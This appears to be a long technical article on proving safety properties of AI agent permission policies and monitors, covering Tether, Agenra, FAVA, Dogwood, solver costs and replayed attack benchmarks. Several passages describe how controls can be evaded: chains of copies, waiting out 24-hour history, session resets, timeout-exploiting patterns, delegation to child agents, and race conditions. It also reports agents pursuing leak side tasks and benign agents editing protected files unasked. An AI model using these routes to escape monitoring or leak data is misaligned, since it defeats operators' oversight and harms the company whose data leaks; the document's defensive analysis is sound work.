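- **Read.** If the file holds inventory data, it is Sensitive by part 1, so the memory becomes Sensitive. If the memory already held such data, it was already Sensitive, and reading never lowers its label. The outside host receives nothing.
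- **Write.** If the memory holds inventory data, it is Sensitive, so the file becomes Sensitive. If the file held such data before and some of it survives the write, the file also keeps its old label. The outside host receives nothing.
- **Copy.** The second file now holds inventory data exactly when the first one does, and it has the first one's label. Since part 1 was true of the first file, it is now true of the second. The outside host receives nothing.
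- **Upload.** The policy allows this only for a Public file. By part 1, a file that held inventory data would be Sensitive, so this one holds none, and the outside host receives none.

A denied action changes nothing, so both parts hold after any number of proposed actions. The argument doesn't depend on the number of files, so it also covers an agent that creates thousands of them.

It assumes that an upload carries only the contents of the file. A real request also has a web address and headers, which the agent composes and could fill with text from its memory. The full policy of Sistla and colleagues prevents such leaks by checking the memory's label as well as the file's on every upload. This is a serious restriction for this company, because once the agent itself has read the inventory, it can't upload even an untouched copy of status.txt to GitHub.

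### A faulty rule and a forgetful model

Suppose a programmer forgets that a write should pass on the memory's label, so the file keeps its old label. The proof still works for reading, copying and uploading, but fails for writing. When the memory holds inventory data and is Sensitive, the agent can write that data into the Public file report.txt and the file stays Public, which makes Part 1 false. A failed step does not prove that there is a leak, because the agent may be unable to reach the state it starts from. Here the agent can reach that state by reading servers.csv, so the sequence "read servers.csv, write report.txt, upload report.txt" is a witness to the leak.

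The choice of property also matters. If the company had tried to prove only that the agent can never upload a file labelled Sensitive, the proof would have succeeded despite the faulty rule, because the policy checks that label. The property has to be about the data, and part 1 connects the data to the labels.

A correct policy can also fail a check if the model is too coarse. To save effort, a tool might record each file's possible contents and possible labels without recording which go together. If the agent may have copied the inventory over report.txt, the file's contents may be harmless or confidential, and its label may be Public or Sensitive. The tool has to consider all four combinations, including confidential contents with a Public label, so it reports a leak.

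This model is sound because it includes every real state, but the alarm is false. Its witness would be "copy servers.csv over report.txt, upload report.txt", and the real policy denies the upload when the sequence is replayed. The same alarm would appear for almost any policy that uses labels to decide on uploads. Changing the policy would not help, so the fix is to make the model more precise by restoring the link between contents and label.

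### A machine-checked proof for 24 rules

Tether applies the same kind of argument to a much larger policy. Its state has three parts, ⟨𝒯, 𝒫, σ⟩:

- 𝒯 is the label of the agent's memory.
- 𝒫 is the agent's privilege, either ordinary user or administrator.
- σ gives the labels of every resource, such as a file or a network host. A file's contents have one label, and attributes such as its location and size have their own.

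In the policy Sistla and colleagues tested, each label has a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and a trust level (Trusted or Untrusted). Data combined from several sources gets the highest confidentiality level among them and is Untrusted if any source is.

There are eleven kinds of action, including the four in the inventory case. Some of the others cover less obvious ways to leak secrets. When a program creates a file, for instance, the new file's attributes inherit the labels of everything the program has read, because an agent could otherwise hide a secret in a directory's name. To find out which actions a command performs, Tether runs it on a temporary layer over the file system and records its system calls. Tether holds each outgoing request until the policy has allowed everything up to that point, and keeps file changes only if the policy allows them all.

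Sistla and colleagues state the multi-step question as a theorem in Lean that no finite sequence of actions, run under Π from S₀, ends in a bad state. Users can also replace the starting state with a condition, such as "the agent has not yet seen Secret data", and the theorem then covers every state that meets it. Because Lean checks every proof or counterexample that a language model drafts, a mistake by the model can waste time but can't produce a false theorem. People still have to check that the bad state is the one they care about.

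The tested policy has 24 rules, in four groups that cover secrets, system files, network traffic and privileges. Sistla and colleagues proved that seven invariants hold under it, from every initial state and for action sequences of any length.

| Invariant | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| No secret access | If the agent starts without Secret data, such data never enters its memory |
| No tainted escalation | After seeing Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the agent can't raise its privilege |
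| System integrity | The agent can't create, change or delete protected system files, apart from listed exceptions |
| No tainted protected edits | After seeing Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the agent can't change even those exceptions, except cache files |
| No exfiltration | Secret data reaches only local hosts, and Sensitive data only those and the application's own services |
| Host blocklist | No data reaches a blocked host |
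| Host allowlist | If the operator sets an allowlist, the agent can contact only local hosts, application services and hosts declared for the task |

The two host lists and system integrity hardly need induction. The policy denies the relevant actions in every state, so a single-action proof would be enough. The others depend on what the agent has already done. For "no secret access", only two of the eleven actions can raise the memory's label: reading a resource and receiving a reply from the network. The policy denies both when the data is Secret, so the memory's label never reaches Secret. The invariant also covers the data itself, whatever its label, so Sistla and colleagues define the flow of data separately from the labels, much as part 1 of the inventory proof does.

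The names of some invariants suggest more protection than the theorems prove. "No exfiltration" doesn't cover Internal data, and without an allowlist the policy lets the agent send such data to any host that isn't blocked. The proof is correct, but the protection depends on the labels people choose. The published defaults label /etc/shadow, the file that holds password hashes on Linux, as Internal. An agent that can read this file could send it to a stranger's server without breaking the invariant, unless the operator raised the label or restricted the hosts.

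Tether offers another way to impose a maximum policy. A policy can contain a clause that *requires* a second policy, so both must allow an action. A proof in Lean shows that no other rule can override the second policy's denials. If an operator uses this clause to add the maximum to every candidate, each resulting policy is contained in the maximum without the need for a containment query. The query is still useful to reviewers because it reveals when a proposal exceeds the maximum, whereas the clause removes the excess permissions without reporting them.

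All these theorems concern abstract actions such as "copy", so they hold for the real machine only if Tether translates system calls correctly. No proof covers this translation. Sistla and colleagues test it by generating random chains of file operations and carrying out each one in a randomly chosen way, for example as a shell pipeline or a direct transfer inside the kernel. They then compare Tether's decision and final labels with the correct ones. This testing and attacks by another agent exposed faults that they fixed. In replays of recorded attacks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope.

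### When permissions run out

Decisions can depend on the past because of limited-use permissions as well as labels. When a permission can be used only once, even a change that allows more can break work that used to succeed. Shivakumar and colleagues explain this with a task that may delete two objects, A and B, once each. The system keeps a ledger, which is an ordered list of permissions with a count of the uses left for each. Each call takes one use from the first matching permission that has any left.

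The original ledger has one deletion of B, followed by one deletion of A. Now somebody widens the first permission to cover either object.

| Calls | Original ledger | Widened ledger |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | Both succeed | Both succeed |
| A, then B | Both succeed | The second fails |
| A, then A | The second fails | Both succeed |

In the widened ledger, deleting A uses up the first permission, which leaves no permission for the legitimate task of deleting B. The second permission is still available, so the agent can delete A again, which the original ledger ruled out. A check of single requests would miss both effects, because the widened ledger covers every request the original did. A test run that happened to delete B first would also miss them.

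The earlier argument that a policy contained in a safe maximum is itself safe assumed that an allowed action has the same effect under both policies. That assumption fails here because part of the effect is the charge to the ledger, and the two ledgers charge different permissions, so they are in different states after the first call.

A better method of choosing permissions can't remove the problem in general. Suppose one permission covers calls A and B, another covers A and C, and each can be used only once, for either of its calls. If the first call is A, the system has to use up one of the permissions without knowing whether B or C will follow. Whichever it picks, one of those two calls would then be refused. Shivakumar and colleagues credit this result to work by Barth and Mitchell on digital licences.

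Agenra therefore leaves the method of charging alone and checks each revision with a simulation, a relation between the states of the old ledger and those of the new one. The relation has to satisfy two conditions:

- The two starting states are related.
- Whenever two states are related and the old ledger can pay for a call, the new ledger can pay for it too, and the resulting states are again related.

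By induction, every sequence of calls that worked before still works, whatever its length. The relation is an invariant about a pair of systems.

Raising quotas is a simple case. The relation is "every permission in the new ledger has at least as many uses left as the same permission in the old one". Suppose the old ledger charges a call to its third permission. The new ledger charges the call to the third or an earlier one. If it charges the third, both lose one use and the relation still holds. If it charges an earlier one, that permission must have been exhausted in the old ledger, because otherwise the old ledger would have charged it. The same permission in the new ledger has at least zero uses left after the charge, which is all the relation requires.

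The same reasoning works for adding permissions at the end of the ledger and for swapping neighbouring permissions when no single call could match both. For other revisions with finite quotas, a Python program proposes a relation and Lean checks it. The widened ledger fails this check. After A is deleted, the old ledger allows B but the new one doesn't, so no suitable relation exists.

Shivakumar and colleagues tried this on 51 revisions that they wrote themselves. The checks certified all 21 that preserved the required work and none of the 30 that didn't, but these numbers don't show how often the method would work on revisions from practice. The researchers also certified a real change in Dyad, an open-source app builder, which raised an agent's quota of free messages from five to ten. Dyad restores a message to the quota when sending fails and resets the quota over time. Their model of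 Dyad leaves out both, so the certificate covers only a run of successful messages within one quota period.

A certificate assumes that the task starts afresh, that the agent makes one call at a time, that the tools stay the same, and that outside services return the same results under both ledgers. It also relies on the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to Lean. The proof doesn't cover tasks in which an operator changes the ledger halfway through. A revision that the check rejects may still be harmless.

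A revision can also be unsafe even if it preserves legitimate work. For example, raising the send limit in the report task keeps every old sequence working but allows the second message to Alice. Operators need a certificate that legitimate sequences still work and a separate proof or search to check that the revision doesn't allow forbidden ones.

### Proving the program that enforces the rules

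Step-by-step matching can also connect a specification to the program that implements it. Moon and Varshney use it in their theorem about agent frameworks, which treats the AI as a source of arbitrary actions. They prove that an abstract specification obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. Then they show that each step of a more detailed model of the framework matches a step of the specification with the same action, and that the model's step is safe whenever the specification's is. By induction, the detailed model obeys the policy on every run. Dafny checks both parts and compiles the verified source into Python.

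For PocketFlow, which they gave an interface with four types of action, they proved three invariants:

- The agent reads files only under a configured workspace directory.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It never exceeds a fixed number of steps.

The proof covers runs of any length, but the first two rules concern each action separately, and the third only keeps a count. If the workspace is /work and the approved tools include copying and uploading, the inventory leak satisfies all three rules. The proof establishes that the framework enforces its rules on every run, but not that the rules together keep the inventory inside the company. The theorem allows properties that depend on the state, so someone could add labels to the model and prove a stronger property. Moon and Varshney warn that if the interface includes a general tool such as a shell, the guarantee is only as strong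 as the restrictions on that tool.

Moon and Varshney also found that a proof can succeed without proving anything useful. In their system, language models write the specification by filling in a template. In one test, the template didn't fit the program, which was a document-search agent. A model with access to the program's code left one of the template's records empty, so the rule "every recorded action is permitted" was true only because nothing was recorded. The proof passed Dafny and three automatic checks of the specification's quality. They propose adding a test that the record can be non-empty, which would have caught the error. Agenra's "vacuous" verdict guards against a related mistake, in which a policy appears safe because nothing useful can happen.

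### Rules that look back over a run

A system can take past actions into account without proving anything about future ones. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which is easy to mistake for a multi-step proof because it uses an SMT solver. A language model reads the task and the record of the run and lists the files, actions, destinations and obligations involved. An ordinary program turns this list into a graph that shows where data has gone and what depends on what. Before each action that has an effect, the solver checks whether any forbidden data would reach a forbidden destination.

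In the inventory case, the graph would have an arrow from servers.csv to report.txt and another from report.txt to the upload. The label would spread along both, so FAVA would detect the leak and block step 3, provided the language model had labelled the inventory correctly. But the graph contains only the events so far and the action the agent proposes next. Whenever something new happens, FAVA extends the graph and solves the formula again. Zhang and colleagues claim soundness only for this finite graph. FAVA therefore performs a single-request check that takes earlier events in the run into account. It doesn't prove anything about the sequences that the policy leaves possible.

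One proved result about FAVA extends over time. If FAVA rejects an action, more evidence of sensitive data can't make the same action acceptable later. Only an explicit exception can, such as a trusted step that removes the secrets or the completion of a required task.

A check before every action is useful even without a proof. If the labels and the graph are right, the check blocks the last step of any forbidden flow, so none completes. But an operator who relies on the check alone won't know in advance whether the list of forbidden flows has a gap, or whether the agent will work for hours and then be unable to send its result.

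Developers often want rules about the order of an agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues examined instruction files for coding agents in public GitHub repositories and found such rules in 90% of the projects, for example that the agent must not commit code before running the tests. Dogwood, an open-source language from AWS, can express these rules. It extends Cedar with conditions on past tool calls and accepts every existing Cedar policy. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if, within the past hour, somebody approved a sale of the same number of shares of the same stock. Other conditions can count events, add up amounts, or require something to have stayed true since an earlier event. The service records each session's events and evaluates the rules on every request.

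Dogwood is probably the more natural tool for approvals, required steps and spending limits. Tether has labels but doesn't yet count actions, and Sistla and colleagues name counts and rate limits as a possible extension.

Dogwood is weaker at following data. Sistla and colleagues wrote a rule for the inventory case that forbids uploading a file if the agent copied servers.csv over it in the past 24 hours and hasn't rewritten it since. With a copy tool that reports its source and destination, this rule allows step 1 and denies step 3. If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the rule no longer applies. A second rule can catch chains of two copies, but three copies need a third rule. If there are *m* ways to copy a file, covering every chain of up to *k* copies takes this many patterns:

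*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

With three ways to copy and up to four copies in a chain, there are 120 possible chains. AWS allows 25 policies with conditions on the past in one policy engine, and three such conditions in each policy, so its managed service couldn't cover all the chains.

A single broad rule could instead forbid uploading any file that the agent wrote after somebody read servers.csv. This rule catches chains of every length, but it also blocks a status report copied from a public template. It makes the same kind of mistake as the forgetful model, because it tracks that the inventory was read and that the report changed, but not whether the read affected the change.

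Conditions can use at most the last 24 hours of history, so an agent that copies the inventory and waits a day can upload it. That history also covers only one session, whose identifier the caller supplies. AWS warns that a new session resets any count. The copying rule probably has the same weakness, since report.txt survives into the next session but the record of how it got its contents doesn't. A label stored with the file would avoid this problem. Changing the rules also ends open sessions, because their recorded history no longer fits the rules. This is cautious, and it avoids the mid-task revisions that Agenra's certificates exclude.

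Sistla and colleagues list Dogwood as offering no proofs about whole sequences. The AWS documentation is consistent with this. It describes checks on each request and a log-only mode that shows operators what a rule would decide before they enforce it, but no analysis of future sequences. However, Sistla and colleagues developed a rival system, and an omission from a user guide is weak evidence. Cedar's analysis covers the ordinary Cedar rules within a Dogwood policy, one request at a time. A multi-step proof would have to treat the recorded history as part of the state. For the first copying rule, such a proof would fail, and the counterexample would be two copies followed by an upload.

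## Measured speed and limits of scale

The cost of a policy proof has four sources:

- the number of rules
- the difficulty of the text patterns in those rules
- the number of states the system can be in
- the effort, by a person or a machine, of finding an invariant

A single-action proof involves only the rules and their patterns, and usually takes a fraction of a second. A multi-step proof also requires either searching the states or finding an invariant that makes the search unnecessary.

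### Rules and patterns

A policy's formula grows in proportion to its number of rules, but the solver's work can grow much faster. In a containment query, a witness has to fall outside every allow rule in the maximum policy. If the maximum has 20 allow rules and each restricts the host, the method and the path, a request can fail to match each rule in three ways, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Solvers seldom try them all, because one contradiction usually rules out many at once.

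Patterns can be hard even in a policy with a single rule. In AWS policies, \* matches any run of characters and ? matches exactly one, so a pattern made of a \*, the letter b and then 20 question marks matches any text whose 21st character from the end is b. For an automaton that reads from left to right, the end of the text could come after any character, so it has to record which of the last 21 characters were b. This takes 2²¹ states, about two million, and every further question mark doubles the number.

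Backes and colleagues found that the general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 were also sensitive to how a question was encoded. A small change in the encoding could keep a solver from ever finishing a question it had answered quickly before.

### Timings for single actions

Backes and colleagues measured Zelkova on one million randomly selected policy questions in 2018, and it answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds. That time includes reading the policies, translating them into a formula, solving it and returning the result. Zelkova ran on AWS Lambda, a service that runs programs without the user managing a server. The paper doesn't report policy sizes or the median and slowest response times, and its chart of response times ends at 200 milliseconds. At ten million questions a day, the slowest 1% would be 100,000 questions whose response times are unknown.

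Cutler and colleagues report that a question about the Cedar policies of their example applications takes an average of 75.1 milliseconds to encode and solve. One of these applications is a to-do list program that they introduce with five rules, so the average is probably for small policies. It also gives little information about how long the slowest questions take.

A tool that looks for redundant rules by comparing every rule with every other needs 999,000 containment queries for a policy of 1,000 rules. At 75 milliseconds each, the queries would take about 21 hours if run one after another. Skipping pairs of rules that concern different actions would save much of that time.

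When Cedar checks a single request, it similarly evaluates only the rules relevant to that request, which made these checks 10 to 18 times faster on average in one version of the examples. A proof covers all requests, so it can't skip rules this way, although it can be split into a separate question for each action.

Backes and colleagues also recorded which of their three solvers answered first on one million questions with unsatisfiable formulas and one million with satisfiable ones. Their own automata-based solver was never the fastest on the unsatisfiable formulas. It was the fastest on 525 of the satisfiable ones, often where the other two would have run forever. In their experience, an unsatisfiable formula always had a contradiction among its simple text conditions, which the general-purpose solvers find quickly. A witness has to satisfy every condition, including the difficult patterns.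 Proofs were therefore easier to find than witnesses in this setting, even though a proof covers infinitely many requests. The sample includes only questions that received an answer, so it doesn't show how often all three solvers failed.

### What a billion queries a day shows

In 2018, Zelkova handled between a few million and tens of millions of calls a day. The abstract of *Zelkova*, a later talk about running the service, gives over a billion SMT queries a day five years after launch, although the talk's title gives only "100 Million+". Whalen's 2023 talk, *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale*, also gives more than a billion a day, but that figure covers all uses of SAT and SMT solvers at AWS, including checks of networks, code and hardware. All these figures are old and may be far from the current volume.

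Such volumes show that it is practical to check routine questions whenever a policy changes and to repeat the checks on a schedule. They don't show that hard questions get answers, because they include calls that time out. Many calls repeat the same ready-made checks. In 2018, for example, Amazon's security tools rescanned internal accounts at regular intervals. One question can also produce several queries, since a full comparison of two policies runs in both directions and Zelkova sends its work to several solvers. Whalen acknowledges that some large queries about code and hardware are at the limits of what solvers can handle.

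AWS customers also had no reason to make the questions difficult. An agent that wants a broad permission might have one.

### When the solver gives no answer

A timeout or an "unknown" answer means the solver has found neither a proof nor a witness, so the policy may be safe or unsafe.

If a gateway approved every proposal for which the solver found no witness within five seconds, an agent might get a broad permission approved by combining it with a difficult pattern, like the one with 20 question marks. Refusing whenever there is no proof removes that advantage. A mistaken refusal delays the work until a person reviews the proposal or the agent writes a simpler rule, but a mistaken approval may release a file that nobody can get back.

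According to its guide, *Policy Prover* limits each query to five seconds by default, about 30 times as long as Zelkova needed for 99% of its questions. The guide says complex policies with thousands of rules may need more, but it gives no measured times. It explains what users see when the formula is satisfiable or unsatisfiable, but not when a query times out. Operators should test what happens after a timeout before they let any program act on the result. Agenra has a separate verdict, "inconclusive", for timeouts, exhausted budgets and errors, so that they aren't mistaken for "bounded safe".

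Refusing a change leaves the old policy in force, which is a mistake if the change was meant to tighten it. Suppose an operator discovers a leak and deletes the permit rule that caused it. If the tool requires a proof before accepting the change and the solver times out, the leak stays open. In Cedar, deleting a permit rule can't allow any new request, so this change doesn't need a solver.

### Twenty files and four labels

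For sequences of actions, the number of states soon becomes the main problem. Suppose a system has 20 files, each labelled Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, and the agent's memory has one of the same four labels. The number of possible states is 4²¹, or about 4.4 trillion. A program that examined a million states a second would take 51 days, and it would need about 550 gigabytes just to record which states it had visited, at one bit per state. With ten more files, the time rises to about 146,000 years.

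Tether's labels also include a trust level, which makes eight possible labels, and the agent has one of two privilege levels. For the same 20 files, this gives 2⁶⁴ states, about 18 quintillion, not counting the separate labels on attributes such as a file's location. Many of these states may be unreachable, but a program that lists states has to explore to find out which.

The table shows what other methods would have to examine in the example with 4.4 trillion states.

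| Method | What the tool examines | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | 256 states, with the files merged into three groups | Differences between files in a group |
| Symmetry | 7,084 states, if all files are interchangeable | Rules that single out a file |
| Bounds | Sequences up to a chosen length | All longer sequences |
| Induction | One action from an arbitrary state | A fully automatic answer |

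Abstraction could merge the files by directory and keep only the highest label in each group. The three groups and the memory would each have one of four labels, which gives 4⁴ = 256 states. But one Sensitive file in the scratch directory would then make the whole group Sensitive, so the tool could not determine whether the status report is clean, and it would raise false alarms.

Symmetry applies when the rules and the definition of a bad state treat all the files alike. Only the number of files with each label then matters, such as how many are Secret. There are 1,771 ways to divide 20 files among four labels, and the memory's label multiplies this by four. This simplification loses no accuracy, but few real policies treat every file alike. If the rules single out two files, such as servers.csv and report.txt, and treat the other 18 alike, the number of states rises to 85,120.

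Bounding the number of actions in a search can still leave too many sequences to check one by one. With 20 files, there are 20 possible reads, 20 writes, 20 uploads and 380 ways to copy one file over another, or 440 actions in total. Without the policy's denials, there are about 16 trillion sequences of five actions, more than the number of states. A bounded search therefore needs a way to recognise states it has already visited, or a solver that can rule out many sequences at once.

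Induction avoids these counts altogether, since the inventory proof has the same four cases however many files there are.

In role administration, which researchers have studied for much longer than agents, a well-chosen assumption can greatly reduce the number of combinations an analysis must check. With 20 roles, one user can have any of 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, which a computer can easily list. Tracking 100 users together raises the number to 2²⁰⁰⁰, which has more than 600 digits. Assuming separate administration, described earlier, lets an analysis consider one user at a time, so it only has to check about a million combinations.

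### Timings for sequences

Shivakumar and colleagues measured how long it takes to search sequences and to check a revision by induction. Their search covers the task in which an agent sends a report to Alice, with six tools and a reviewer. It visits every node (a point that some sequence of events leads to) up to the bound.

| How the search stores nodes | Sends allowed | Bound (events) | Nodes visited | Time | Memory |
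|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all of them | 1 | 6 | 66,575 | 0.8 s | 118 MiB |
| Keeps only the current path | 1 | 6 | 66,575 | 0.8 s | 35 MiB |
| Keeps only the current path | 1 | 8 | 12,334,711 | 154 s | 35 MiB |
| Keeps only the current path | 2 | 8 | 12,334,747 | 159 s | 35 MiB |

Adding two more events multiplied the number of nodes by 185. Another increase of that size would turn two and a half minutes into about eight hours. The version that keeps every node reached its limit of 250,000 nodes at seven events. Keeping only the current path solves the memory problem but not the time problem, because the search doesn't merge sequences that lead to the same state. Each row shows a single run on a local machine, so the small differences in time mean little.

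Adding data sources has a similar effect. In 24 further tests with a budget of only 2,000 nodes, models with four sources used up the budget at six or more events, and models with eight sources did so at five or more. Shivakumar and colleagues conclude that the method suits small workflows. On very small ones, fixed overhead such as starting the program takes up most of the time. A payment example with 54 nodes took 81 milliseconds, and a delivery example with 416 nodes took 86.

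Checking a revision was much faster. The measurements covered 15 cases with 4 to 128 permissions, each timed three times. Median check times for the accepted revisions ranged from 70 to 142 milliseconds. Proposing the argument for the checker took up to 93 milliseconds more. The certificates in these cases covered only simple changes, such as raising a quota, so the times don't apply to difficult induction proofs.

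Even this check can grow too large when permissions refer to things the agent will look up later, such as Alice's address, because the checker has to consider every combination of values they could have. With eight known resources, each unknown has nine possible values, including "not yet known". For eight sample requests, three unknowns require 8 × 9³ = 5,832 rows, but five require 472,392. The tool's limit is 200,000 rows, so it rejected the case with five unknowns.

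Enforcing a policy takes far less time than analysing it. In Agenra, complete workflows of three to five calls took between 1.3 and 3 milliseconds, including the tools' own running time. Tether does more work for each command because it records every system call. Sistla and colleagues report that this noticeably slowed their experiments but give no figure.

### The effort of finding an invariant

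Sistla and colleagues used a language model to write the proofs of Tether's seven invariants. Their paper doesn't report proof lengths, running times, costs or the number of failed attempts, so there is no basis for estimating how much time or money the same guarantees would take for another policy with 24 rules.

To develop the policy, the researchers had a language model propose a version, ran it on recorded agent sessions to find rules that blocked too much or too little, and checked the invariants again in Lean. They repeated this until the invariants held and the policy no longer blocked too much harmless work. Each change to the rules can break a proof, so this work continues for as long as the policy keeps changing. For comparison, they put the work on practical policies for SELinux, a Linux security system, at around five years, although that time went into designing policies rather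 than proving things about them.

Torlak's 500 person-hours of proof work on Cedar produced proofs about the language, so every Cedar policy benefits from them. An invariant such as "no Secret data enters the agent's memory", however, has to be proved for each policy, or once for a maximum policy that contains the others.

### Policies that change during a run

A proven maximum makes frequent policy changes practical. If a containment query takes a tenth of a second, checking 100 proposals a day takes ten seconds of computing. The gateway can also check proposals separately. If two proposals each stay within the maximum, a policy that combines their rules does too, because every request it allows is allowed by at least one of the proposals.

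Replacing the maximum itself is harder. The old proof covers states reached under the old policy, and the new proof may assume a starting state that the system has already left. For example, one of Tether's invariants holds only if the agent starts without Secret data. If the agent read a Secret file under the old policy before the operator installed the new one, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to this agent. To keep the guarantee after the change, the operator needs an invariant that held under the old policy and that the new policy preserves. Otherwise, the safe course is to restart the agent from a clean state.

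Changing a label has a similar problem. Suppose the agent copies status.txt over report.txt while both are Public, and the company later relabels status.txt as Sensitive. The copy in report.txt is still labeled Public, so the agent can upload it. The operator has to find and relabel everything the data may have reached.

### Agents that share files or create other agents

Proofs about single actions combine well across agents. If every new agent's policy is contained in the policy of the agent that created it, a chain of any length stays within the first agent's policy. Checking this takes one query per agent.

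Proofs about sequences don't combine so easily. In the earlier example, one agent reads the inventory and another uploads from scratch space. A separate proof for each can correctly show that the agent alone never sends the inventory out. The two agents together can still send it out, and the proofs don't rule this out because each assumes that nobody else writes to scratch space.

The two proofs do combine if they share an invariant about the common files, such as the inventory proof's invariant extended to cover both agents' memories. One proof shows that no allowed action of the first agent breaks the invariant, and the other shows the same for the second agent. Since no single action can break it, no sequence of the two agents' actions can either. Adding a third agent requires one more proof of the same kind rather than a search through every combination of the three agents' states.

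Creating an agent then counts as another action, and the invariant must still hold afterward. If the parent has read the inventory and puts it into the new agent's instructions, the new agent's memory must start as Sensitive. If it started as Public, the parent could bypass its own label by having the child make the upload. When a permission has a limited number of uses, all the agents must share one count. Otherwise, a parent that may send one message could give each of ten children a copy of that permission, and the children could send ten messages in total, even though each child's policy is contained in the parent's.

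The argument also assumes that actions happen one at a time. Suppose the second agent asks to upload report.txt while it is Public, and the monitor allows it. Before the upload reads the file, the first agent copies the inventory over it. Both decisions were correct when the monitor made them, but the inventory leaves the company. The monitor can prevent this by locking the file until the upload finishes, or by uploading a copy that it made when it checked the label.

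Shivakumar and colleagues prevent such overlaps with a lock that admits one call at a time. Sistla and colleagues leave agents that start other agents to future work. None of the timings given here come from several agents working on the same files, so they don't show how much such a lock would slow those agents down.

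## Tests with agents and reports of real incidents

Published tests with agents mostly measure enforcement, meaning whether the running system stopped a harmful action. A policy proof instead covers every sequence of actions the policy allows, but it holds only in a model of the system. In a test, an agent may do no harm because the policy denied its request, the language model refused to try, or an unrelated check rejected what the agent sent. Only a denial by the policy is evidence about the policy, and the policy would have denied the request even without a proof.

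### NVIDIA's approval experiment

NVIDIA tested using an AI reviewer instead of a developer to decide on proposed policy changes. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, challenger agents tried to obtain write access to a protected GitHub repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. The reviewer made 416 decisions and mistakenly approved one malformed proposal that contained write authority. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

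The sessions total nine hours, so the reviewer made a decision every 78 seconds on average. Few developers could sustain that pace, which supports Watson's argument that permission review fails at the scale of agents. The research site that carries his essay calls NVIDIA's work on automatic approval an "adversarial prototype", so the experiment probably tested a prototype rather than the documented product, in which NVIDIA leaves each decision to a developer.

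Biometric Update attributes the rejection of the mistaken approval to OpenShell as a whole, without identifying the component responsible. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* lists the prover among OpenShell's features but doesn't connect it with this experiment. Neither account establishes that the prover rejected the approval. The word "malformed" suggests a more ordinary explanation, since software that loads a configuration file normally refuses one that breaks its format rules. Such a check would also have refused a malformed request for harmless read access.

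NVIDIA could settle the question by submitting a well-formed rule that grants the same write access. That rule would pass a format check, so only a comparison of permissions could stop it. Under the design proposal for the prover, the new write access would probably count as a finding and go to a reviewer, possibly the same AI that had just approved it. A maximum policy that excludes writes to the repository would be a stronger safeguard, because the reviewer couldn't override it.

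One mistake in 416 decisions is a rate of 0.24%, but this means little unless we know how many of the proposals should have been refused. Biometric Update doesn't report that number, or how many legitimate proposals the reviewer turned down. The second number matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have made no mistaken approvals. There is even less evidence for OpenShell's second check, because only one mistaken approval reached it.

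An earlier test shows how easy it is to credit the wrong control. For its *Decision Coverage Report* (2026), ConstantX, a little-known evaluator, tested NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which ran an agent in an OpenShell sandbox, on 19 adversarial scenarios, six times each. All 114 runs stayed contained, but ConstantX observed no signal from any of the enforcement mechanisms NVIDIA advertised. It attributes the containment to refusals by the language model and silent blocking by the operating system. OpenShell has changed since the test in March 2026, but results like these are still hard to interpret. A policy has to hold against a model that attacks, and a run in which the model refuses to attack doesn't test whether it does.

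### Tether's replay of recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks. The agent does only its main task in benign runs but also pursues a side task, such as leaking data, in harmful ones. MonitoringBenchHonest has system-administration tasks in 88 Linux containers, with four harmful side tasks. LinuxArena has more than 340 software-engineering tasks in ten imitations of production systems, with 81 harmful side tasks.

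The researchers rebuilt each environment inside Tether's sandbox and replayed the recorded actions one at a time. They applied the same 24 rules to every task and varied only the labels and the lists of permitted paths and hosts. They set these from the description of the main task, without using information about the side task.

They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands before they run. They tested Auto Mode with its default rules and again with Tether's policy supplied as text.

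| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Benign runs wrongly blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

These totals exclude runs that needed outside services Sistla and colleagues couldn't imitate, and runs they couldn't replay to the end, such as those where the benchmark's own software triggers the attack after the agent has finished. From the rest, they kept only runs in which every action took place in the foreground, Tether could record it, and Tether's model covered what it did.

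The last filter makes the perfect score much less surprising, because it selects runs by whether Tether can model them. This is a reasonable way to test whether the monitor works as designed, but the score doesn't measure the share of all attacks that Tether would stop.

Sistla and colleagues also looked at the replayable runs outside this set. On MonitoringBenchHonest, 28.2% of runs required a judgement about content, and a further 36.3% used background processes or databases. On LinuxArena, the figures were 22.1% and 71.5%. Tether can detect and block background processes and databases but doesn't model them in detail. Sistla and colleagues don't state exactly which total these percentages refer to. It seems most likely to be all replayable runs, in which case the runs in scope would make up the remaining 35.5% on MonitoringBenchHonest and only 6.4% on LinuxArena.

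The attacks are also less varied than the number 344 suggests. Of the harmful runs, 199 come from MonitoringBenchHonest, where each pursues one of the same four aims. If the runs were independent, 344 successes without a failure would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 0.9%, but runs that share an aim may not be independent.

Some malicious runs can be told apart from honest ones only by judging the content of what the agent writes. Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a payment program. An honest agent edits the program's code, while a malicious one edits the same file and adds a new flaw. Tether records both edits as the same abstract action with the same labels, a write to a file that the task requires the agent to change. A rule that denied the malicious edit would therefore also deny the honest one.

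Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal runtime monitor can handle such runs. This is right for monitors that track data. If the payment program had a formal specification, a prover could check the new code against it, but few programs have one. Sistla and colleagues suggest having a language model classify the edit and pass the result to the policy. Any guarantee would then depend on that classification being correct.

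**Why benign runs set off alarms.** The 74 false alarms have three causes:

- In 50 runs, the agent changed a protected system file although the task hadn't asked for this. Sometimes it was installing a package, and sometimes it was testing whether it had permission to edit the file.
- In 17 runs, a command such as a disk-wide search opened files labelled Sensitive or Secret.
- In seven runs, the agent contacted an outside host that the task hadn't declared.

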